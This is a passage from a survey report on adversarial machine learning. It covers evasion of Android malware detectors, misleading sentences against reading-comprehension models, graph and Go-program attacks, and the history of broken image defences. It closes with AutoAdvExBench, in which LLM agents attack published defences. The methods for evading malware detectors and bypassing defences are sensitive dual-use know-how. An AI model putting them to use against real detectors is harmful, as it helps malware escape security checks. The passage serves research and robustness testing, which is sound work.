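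They tested the attack on two linear detectors, the original DREBIN and Sec-SVM, which spreads its weight more evenly over the features, as some spam filters had done before 2010. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, 66 per cent of them for training and the rest for testing. Before the attack, DREBIN caught 90 per cent of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM caught 69 per cent. The attack evaded both detectors with every app it managed to alter, usually in under 100 seconds per app. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but that matters little to someone who can transplant whole blocks of code.

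The perfect success rate excludes apps on which the transplanting software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues also checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on the attack's design to preserve the malware's behaviour.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks made earlier attacks look more successful than they were. Malware often works in the background, so an app may start normally even after the attack has broken its malicious part. They also report that transplanting code adds many unwanted features and often prevents the app from being rebuilt. Their own attack makes smaller changes, and their test compares the system functions that each app calls before and after alteration. They report high evasion rates against four detectors, and about half as many detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. Biggio and Roli are also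 co-authors of this paper. The group is judging competing attacks, but it has published both its attack and its test, so others can check the comparison.

Training a detector on realistic attacks also takes a lot of computing time. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) estimates that one full session of adversarial training on real program files would take about seven years on the equipment available. The researchers instead altered reports of each program's behaviour, allowing only changes that an attacker could make to the program itself. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares realistic training examples with unrealistic ones that are faster to generate, for text classification, botnet detection and malware. The unrealistic examples protected against realistic attacks only under certain conditions. A malware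 competition at the IEEE SaTML conference in 2025 separated the two kinds of attack, with one track for altered feature lists and another for altered apps, as *DeepTrust* (2025) describes.

Because attackers are restricted to adding things, malware detectors could use a defence that has no counterpart for images. In a monotonic detector, an extra feature can raise the malware score but never lower it, so padding a file with harmless content does not help it evade detection. Inigo Incer and colleagues tried this defence for Windows malware in 2018. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that the detection rate fell by 13 per cent on average and that there were many false alarms. They also proposed testing whether an attacker could evade such a detector by transplanting a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app.

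### Sentences that mislead and words that change

Text poses a different problem, because no program can reliably test whether a reworded sentence keeps its meaning. Jia and Liang largely avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding a sentence instead of rewording one. They used SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question about it.

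Suppose a paragraph says that a bridge in Porto opened in 1886, and a question asks when the Porto bridge opened. An attacker might add "The tunnel in Faro opened in 1921" to the paragraph. The correct answer is still 1886, but a system that looks for a date in the sentence most like the question may answer 1921.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Added sentences of this kind reduced the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75 to 36 per cent. The best system at the time scored 84.7 per cent on the ordinary test, not far below the human score of 91.2 per cent. Unlike image classifiers, which react to changes that people cannot see, these models overlooked a difference that any reader would notice.

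Other attacks change the existing words. Pierazzi and colleagues analyse one called TextBugger, which Jinfeng Li and colleagues presented in 2019. Li's team tested it on several major cloud services and on models they could inspect. Without access to the model's gradients, the attack deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's score changes. It then alters the most influential words by swapping in characters that look alike, as in "terrib1e", or replaces them with words that have similar vectors. A word's vector is a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears.

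Spammers had been misspelling words for the same purpose since the early 2000s. A spelling corrector might undo many such changes, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that the TextBugger study did not explicitly consider preprocessing.

Li and colleagues judged the result by how few characters had changed and by asking people. The number of changed characters is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns "The room is not clean" into "The room is now clean", and a classifier should then change its label from negative to positive. Word vectors can also mislead, because opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts and so can have similar vectors. An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on how carefully its designers discard sentences whose meaning has changed, which ultimately requires human readers.

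*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) lists later attacks that use rewriting rules or automatic paraphrasing to reword text without changing its meaning. Its authors knew of no dataset that combined these reworded examples with misleading sentences like Jia and Liang's, so a model that passed one kind of test could still fail the other.

### Changing a node's neighbours

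A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as user accounts and the connections between them. Graph neural networks label a node using its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change the label without altering the node's own features.

Suppose a simple model averages the suspicion scores of an account and its neighbours, and flags the account if the average is above 0.5. An account with a score of 0.9 has two neighbours with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, so the average is 0.8. If the owner connects it to three ordinary accounts with scores of 0.1, the average falls to 0.45 and the model no longer flags the account.

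*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which changes links and node features to make a model mislabel a chosen node. At about the same time, Hanjun Dai and colleagues studied attacks that change only links. Because people do not judge graphs by eye, Zügner and colleagues also had to define a small change. According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), they required the attack to preserve the distribution of the number of links per node and the pattern of which features occur together. A defender who checks some other statistic might still notice the attack.

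Graph models often train on the same graph that contains the nodes they will later label, so altering the graph before training also poisons the training data. Zügner and colleagues studied attacks both before and after training, and considered poisoning harder. Their changes to the graph also fooled models other than the one they had attacked, even when the attacker knew only part of the graph. Researchers still use Nettack as a test, for example in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

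### Policies that see altered frames

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring rewards. It learns a policy, which is a function from observations to actions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to policies that played four Atari video games from the screen image. A game frame has no correct label, so the attack treats the policy's top-ranked action as correct and changes the pixels to make that action less likely.

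Small perturbations worked against policies trained with each of the three algorithms they tested, although those trained with TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant than those trained with DQN. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study submitted to the same workshop, found the same weakness in a policy that played Pong.

These attackers had to alter the game's image before it reached the policy. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues studied attackers who could only join the game as an opponent. These opponents beat policies that controlled simulated humanoids, but those policies played below human level, and a stronger policy might have resisted the attack better.

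### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They could run its network on any position but did not use its parameters. KataGo learns by playing against itself, whereas the attackers trained a new network by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own side's moves, and the attackers used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo, then used stronger ones.

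Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The group then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

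One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the same trick by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. The adversary itself transferred only weakly to other Go programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network searching 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again.

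Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks evaluate groups of stones by local patterns and fail on large rings. The first three rows of the table show how often the original ring attack beat each program, and the remaining rows show how often a newly trained or retrained adversary did.

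| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

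Searching more positions helps KataGo, but searching 10 million takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The figure for that setting comes from only 50 games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move, so the adversaries beat programs far above human strength.

All the adversaries in the table capture rings, but Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack. In 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network, searching 512 positions per move, their adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then won.

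The repairs did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The programs also learned quickly to resist any attack that stayed fixed. But they did not learn the general idea of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily, so a ring of a slightly different shape could defeat them again. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself. They believe that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

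Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but their result shows that playing better than any human does not by itself make a policy safe from such attacks.

The conditions for a successful attack vary so much between these domains that their success rates cannot be ranked against each other.

| Domain | What the attacker may change | What has to stay the same | How researchers measure success |
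|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | Manifest entries, added or altered code | Malicious behaviour; the app must build and run | Share of previously detected apps that evade the detector |
| Windows malware | Appended bytes, or other content that does not affect execution | Malicious behaviour | Share of malicious files that evade the detector |
| Reading comprehension | Sentences added to the paragraph | The correct answer | Fall in F1 |
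| Text classification | Characters and words | Meaning, as readers judge it | Share of texts whose label changes |
| Graphs | Links and node features | Chosen statistics of the graph | Share of chosen nodes that the model mislabels |
| Video game policies | Pixels of each frame | The frame's appearance | Fall in the game score |
| Go | The attacker's own moves | The rules of the game | Win rate at a stated amount of search |

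## Defences proposed and broken, 2014 to 2026

Researchers have proposed far more defences for image classifiers than for any other kind of model. Most of them train the network on adversarial examples, use a second classifier to detect and reject such inputs, or clean each input before classifying it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. In most of the cases below, the defended network still had adversarial examples, but the original tests were too weak to find them.

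### Hiding the gradient

Defensive distillation seemed to work because of gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks without removing them. Many later defences had the same weakness.

The four-pixel classifier from the beginning of this report, with weights (1, −2, 2, −1), shows how misleading the effect can be. It labels the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) as A. Suppose a defender first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Raising a pixel by 0.01 now leaves the classifier's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack cannot start.

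But an attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, which gives the same direction as before. Moving each pixel by 0.051 in that direction produces (0.149, 0.551, 0.649, 0.951), which the defence rounds to (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0), and the label becomes B. Without the rounding, the attacker would have had to move each pixel by more than 0.083, so the defence makes the classifier easier to fool even though it blocks the usual attack.

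In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described three ways a defence's design can deprive an attacker of useful gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others behave randomly, so a gradient computed on one run is a poor guide to how the network will behave on the next. A third group runs a long chain of computations on each input, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large as it is computed back through the chain.

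They also listed results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack that cannot see the model does better than one that can.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

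None of these should happen if the attack is working properly. For example, an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole image, so if the attack still fails, the attack itself must be faulty. A defence may pass all five checks and still be unsound.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

With the fast gradient sign method, adversarial training, which Szegedy and colleagues had tried in 2013, took much less computation. Networks trained against this single-step attack often learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations it produces, and had no resistance to attacks that took several steps.

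Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the task as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, E is the average over images x with correct labels y, and S is the set of permitted perturbations. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, while in the outer problem the defender looks for parameters that keep this worst loss low. Mądry and colleagues trace this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. If a defender could make the inner maximum small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation would fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker used.

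For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

This is a fast gradient sign step of size α, followed by a projection Π that moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. A pixel that starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 can rise no higher than 0.53. If earlier steps have raised it to 0.525, another step of 0.01 would take it to 0.535, so the projection sets it to 0.53.

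Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently is.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images.

The last step treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the network's parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the function is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

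The method also depends on PGD finding perturbations close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at widely separated points with nearly equal losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a network that withstood PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. The experiment did not prove this, and they acknowledged that an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss could exist.

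Training against PGD needed a larger network than ordinary training, because a boundary that keeps every image's whole neighbourhood on the correct side has to bend more than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks had learned to classify images with ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

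The main experiments used 40 steps with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The percentages below are the accuracies of the two adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
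| PGD, strongest version tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest transfer from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design had 6.4 per cent accuracy against the fast gradient sign method. The strongest MNIST attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, and the strongest CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps.

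In the table, attacks with more steps did more damage, and attacks with access to the network did more damage than attacks through a copy, which is the opposite of what gradient masking produces. Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure networks were "within reach". The digit results perhaps justified this, but on CIFAR-10 the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and they called its robustness far from satisfactory. They published both networks and invited others to attack them.

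Adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs about eight gradient computations per step, where ordinary training needs one. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The MNIST network lost accuracy sharply once the perturbation budget was a little above the 0.3 used in training, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that training against L-infinity perturbations gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

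Mądry and colleagues also gave an example of how unreliable a test with one weak attack can be. An earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues had used only the fast gradient sign method and reported 70 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which a classifier can label correctly only by luck.

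### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Some defences only try to detect adversarial inputs, which can seem easier than classifying them correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the published detection methods they examined. An attacker who knows about a detector can treat "flagged" as one more label and look for an input that avoids both it and the correct label. Testing a detector only on examples that weren't designed to evade it may therefore make it look much better than it is.

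The next large re-evaluation covered papers accepted at ICLR 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine that claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of these defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budget and assumptions that each paper had chosen. The last column below gives accuracy under their attacks.

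| Defence | Source of the trouble | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No useful gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | No useful gradient | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | No useful gradient | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
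| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the budgets differ between rows. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, was attacked with a budget of 0.015, half of that used against most of the other CIFAR-10 defences. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16 per cent, which held up.

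Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the encoding removes small changes and also the gradient. The designers reported 50 per cent accuracy under direct attack for the encoding alone and 80 per cent when it was combined with adversarial training. Examples transferred from another network lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67 per cent, which was a warning sign because the direct attack should have been at least as effective.

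Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the defended network normally to get its output, but replaced the encoding with a similar smooth function when they computed the gradient. They called the method backward pass differentiable approximation. It works like ignoring the rounding in the four-pixel example. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still succeeds. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for the network with the encoding alone and to 30 per cent for the one that also used adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47 per cent. Adding the encoding made the adversarially trained network less robust because it weakened the attack used in training.

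Researchers used a different method to attack random defences, averaging over the random choices. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some neurons at random each time the network runs. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, whereas the new attack averaged ten gradients at every step. Another defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border. Its designers reported 32.8 per cent accuracy against an attack on a small set of these choices, and wrote that an attack covering many more would be computationally "impossible". Expectation over transformation, the method that had produced the turtle labelled "rifle", does not need to try every combination because it averages over a random sample of them. It made the defended network give a chosen wrong label every time.

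PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a model of what ordinary images look like to pull an input back towards them before classifying it. PixelDefend had claimed 46 per cent accuracy under attack. The attack on Defense-GAN was the only one that partly failed. The generative model could produce digits that fooled the classifier, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged and failed. The real version uses an imperfect search to find its reconstructions, which disrupted the attack and limited its success rate to 45 per cent.

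It is a little unfair to include the intrinsic dimensionality method in the table, because its designers said they had proposed it to study adversarial examples and not as a defence. But they had also argued that it was hard to evade, and examples that the network misclassified with high confidence evaded it even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew the rule of adaptive evaluation from these cases, though the study of ten detectors had already proposed parts of it. Under this rule, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, uses everything known about it, and has no restrictions except those in the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may attack again. Extra computing time for the attacker does not count as robustness, so if attacks succeed equally often against two defences, one that takes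 ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

They also recommended combining attacks image by image. If one attack fools a network on images 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and another fools it on images 5 to 8, each alone leaves the network with 60 per cent accuracy. An attacker who tries both on each image reduces accuracy to 20 per cent.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

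By 2020 the rule was widely known, and a long guide to testing defences had appeared in 2019. Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry chose thirteen recent defences to see whether testing had improved, and broke them all. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected to find clear progress.

Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, whereas earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. But the adaptive attacks were too weak, and the defences failed because, like those of 2018, they relied on making gradient descent difficult. Several of the papers had argued at length that their results did not depend on this.

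Carlini gave three reasons why such papers kept appearing. Attacking one's own work well is hard, especially for people without a security background. Each of the major machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the available experts to review, so some got through by luck. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence also gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely publish negative results. He also blamed reviewers for expecting a defence to work under every threat model, which favoured exaggerated claims over modest ones that might be true.

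The four researchers picked defences they found interesting, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate the share of published defences that fail. It is good evidence that acceptance by a leading conference was little assurance that a defence worked, and that including an adaptive attack in its evaluation was not enough to show that it did.

### Certificates from added noise

Testing can only show that a network resists the attacks tried. Some researchers therefore looked for defences whose robustness could be proved, and the 2018 study had left out two ICLR papers of this kind. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, became the best-known method for large networks because it works without any information about the network's layers.

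The defender starts with an ordinary classifier f and adds random noise to the input many times. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. If f gives that label with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.25, a label that f gives 90 per cent of the time has a certified radius of 0.32, and one that it gives 99 per cent of the time has a radius of 0.58.

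The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the altered image. If the perturbation is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, and the frequency of a label cannot differ much between them. The attacker's best case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the perturbation. In that case a perturbation of size s lowers the label's probability from p to

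Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as s is less than R, and for any other classifier the probability falls by no more than this.

The four-pixel classifier has a flat boundary of this kind. Its weight vector has length √10, so noise with σ = 0.25 makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.79. The original score is 0.5, so the classifier still outputs label A in 74 per cent of cases. The formula gives a radius of 0.16, which is exactly the distance from the image to the boundary.

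This guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot establish. But it applies to g, not f, and ensures only that the label will not change, so a wrong label can also have a large certified radius. It also depends on an estimate of p, which requires the defender to run the network thousands of times per image and accept a small chance that the estimate is wrong. With 100,000 samples and a one in a thousand chance of error, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every sample gets the same label. Raising σ would allow a larger radius, but more noise makes the images harder for f to recognise.

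The radius is also an L2 distance. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes an L2 change of 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.5. A certificate with that radius gives no assurance about a sticker, or about a rotation that makes an L2 change larger than 0.5.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

An adaptive attack takes an expert days or weeks, and two experts may get different results. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced a quicker check called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful change, and one searches at random without using a gradient, which helps against gradient masking. The user does not have to tune anything, so a badly chosen setting can no longer make a defence look strong. Croce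 and colleagues wrote that nearly all the defences they tested with AutoAttack in a large-scale comparison were less robust than originally reported.

RobustBench's maintainers built its leaderboard on AutoAttack. They argued that a standard attack can estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts which defences may enter. According to the project's documentation, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, an eligible network must have a usable gradient and must classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. These requirements exclude roughly the three sources of trouble in the 2018 study. The maintainers exempt defences with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing, from their suspicion of networks that break these rules.

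Keane Lucas and colleagues, including Carlini, later supported the rule against randomness. According to Carlini's *List of Publications*, they argue that randomness makes a defence harder to test and helps an attacker who keeps trying. For example, if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a randomised network, twenty independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

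A late-2020 copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking shows how much published defences differed under the same test. All the entries below have a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry, with extra training data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry without extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
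| k-Winners-Take-All (ICLR 2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% |
| Restricted hidden space (ICCV 2019) | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation (ICLR 2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Two defences from leading conferences had almost no robustness. By contrast, three years of better attacks had lowered the 45.8 per cent accuracy that Mądry and colleagues originally reported by less than two percentage points. For the network at the top of the table, the entrants' own attack reduced accuracy to 65.87 per cent and AutoAttack reduced it to 65.88, so the automatic test did about as well as a specialised one. This is expected for adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are usable, but it may not hold for unusual designs. The maintainers therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's output includes a warning that its figure may be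 too high.

Defences kept improving, but slowly and with far more training data. *Initial Query*, a test prompt for language models on Carlini's website, contains a later copy of the ranking with entries up to 2024. The top network, from 2023, had 71.07 per cent accuracy under attack and 93.27 per cent on unaltered images. Its designers had added 50 million synthetic images to its training data, a thousand times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. The network was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on unaltered images, but it still misclassified almost three in ten under attack.

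In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take this slow progress on a "toy" problem as a warning about harder ones, and blame it partly on careless testing. Defending small pictures against changes within a budget of 8/255 is a toy problem compared with defending against stickers and malware, but keeping the problem fixed let researchers see which of their ideas worked.

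### Single breaks and automated attackers

Weak defences still appeared at the best security conferences despite the standard test. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted one, AI-Guardian, for 2023. Carlini reports that his attack left it no more robust than an undefended network. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions, sometimes faster than he could have.

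A year later the same conference published Sabre, a defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras that filters and reconstructs an image before classifying it. Carlini's reply, listed in Gwern Branwen's *'adversarial examples' directory*, is subtitled "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre". A bug in test code can hide adversarial examples as well as any deliberate obstacle, and someone who reads only the paper is unlikely to find it.

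The benchmark AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can break defences without an expert's direction. It uses agents, which are language models that can run code, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent gets a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the usual budget. It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

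Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers, almost all of those posted to a large preprint server over ten years, and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they do not mean that the papers were wrong, but they do prevent others from checking the defences. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, to which the team added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

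Their agent worked through four stages. With the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced a working version of 31 of the 51 real defences and obtained some kind of gradient for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. The largest loss came at the first stage, where the agent had to handle untidy research code before it could attempt an attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version does not have. Masked gradients caused the later failures. In one case the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which gave no useful direction for the attack.

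The version ICML published in July 2025 (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds results for a newer model and for several agents combined.

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so success on tidy problems did not reliably predict success on real ones. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. That probably made little difference to the early scores, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help it. A successful attack here does not settle whether a defence works, because the team sometimes used simplified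 versions or settings that may not have been the best. The attackers are models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

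## How the field organised itself, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and others first released CleverHans, a free library of standard attacks and defences, so that researchers testing a network would not have to write their own. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

Two more libraries followed, Foolbox from researchers at the University of Tübingen in 2017 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) from IBM in 2018. A few lines of Foolbox code can run the fast gradient sign method on a set of images at eight budgets and report which attempts succeeded at each. The results give a curve of success against budget, the form in which Biggio and Roli wanted researchers to report security tests. ART also covers poisoning and attacks that steal a model or information about its training data. In 2020, IBM handed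 ART to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

These libraries let two groups run the same attack on different networks and compare the results. But the libraries could supply only standard attacks, so someone still had to design an attack for each new defence, preferably someone with no stake in the defence's success.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, held a competition in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences, and both sides wanted to win. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out that a new attack may look strong only because the researcher who tested it implemented the defence badly.

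The contest had three tracks, for programs that made classifiers give any wrong label, programs that made them give a chosen wrong label, and classifiers built to resist both. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images similar to those in ImageNet. For each batch of 100 images, they drew an L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 at random. If an attack exceeded the budget, they moved the image back within it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by entrants to a later contest, explains that such limits were meant to keep the changes imperceptible and the computation practical.

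The attackers could not inspect the defences or send them queries, so they relied on adversarial images made with other models transferring to the defences. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly. A program that crashed or ran out of time earned no points for the images it missed, and the organisers did not use that program to score the opposing side.

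Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences to the final round in October 2017. The published totals imply that 145 of the attacks and 105 of the defences ran well enough to be scored. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. In the table, a program's worst case is its score against the one opponent that did best against it.

| Track | Winner's average | Organisers' best baseline | Winner's worst case | Best worst case of any entry |
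|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: images labelled correctly | 95.3% | 77.3% | 11.8% | 53.6% |
| Untargeted attack: images mislabelled | 78.2% | 34.6% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Targeted attack: chosen label produced | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

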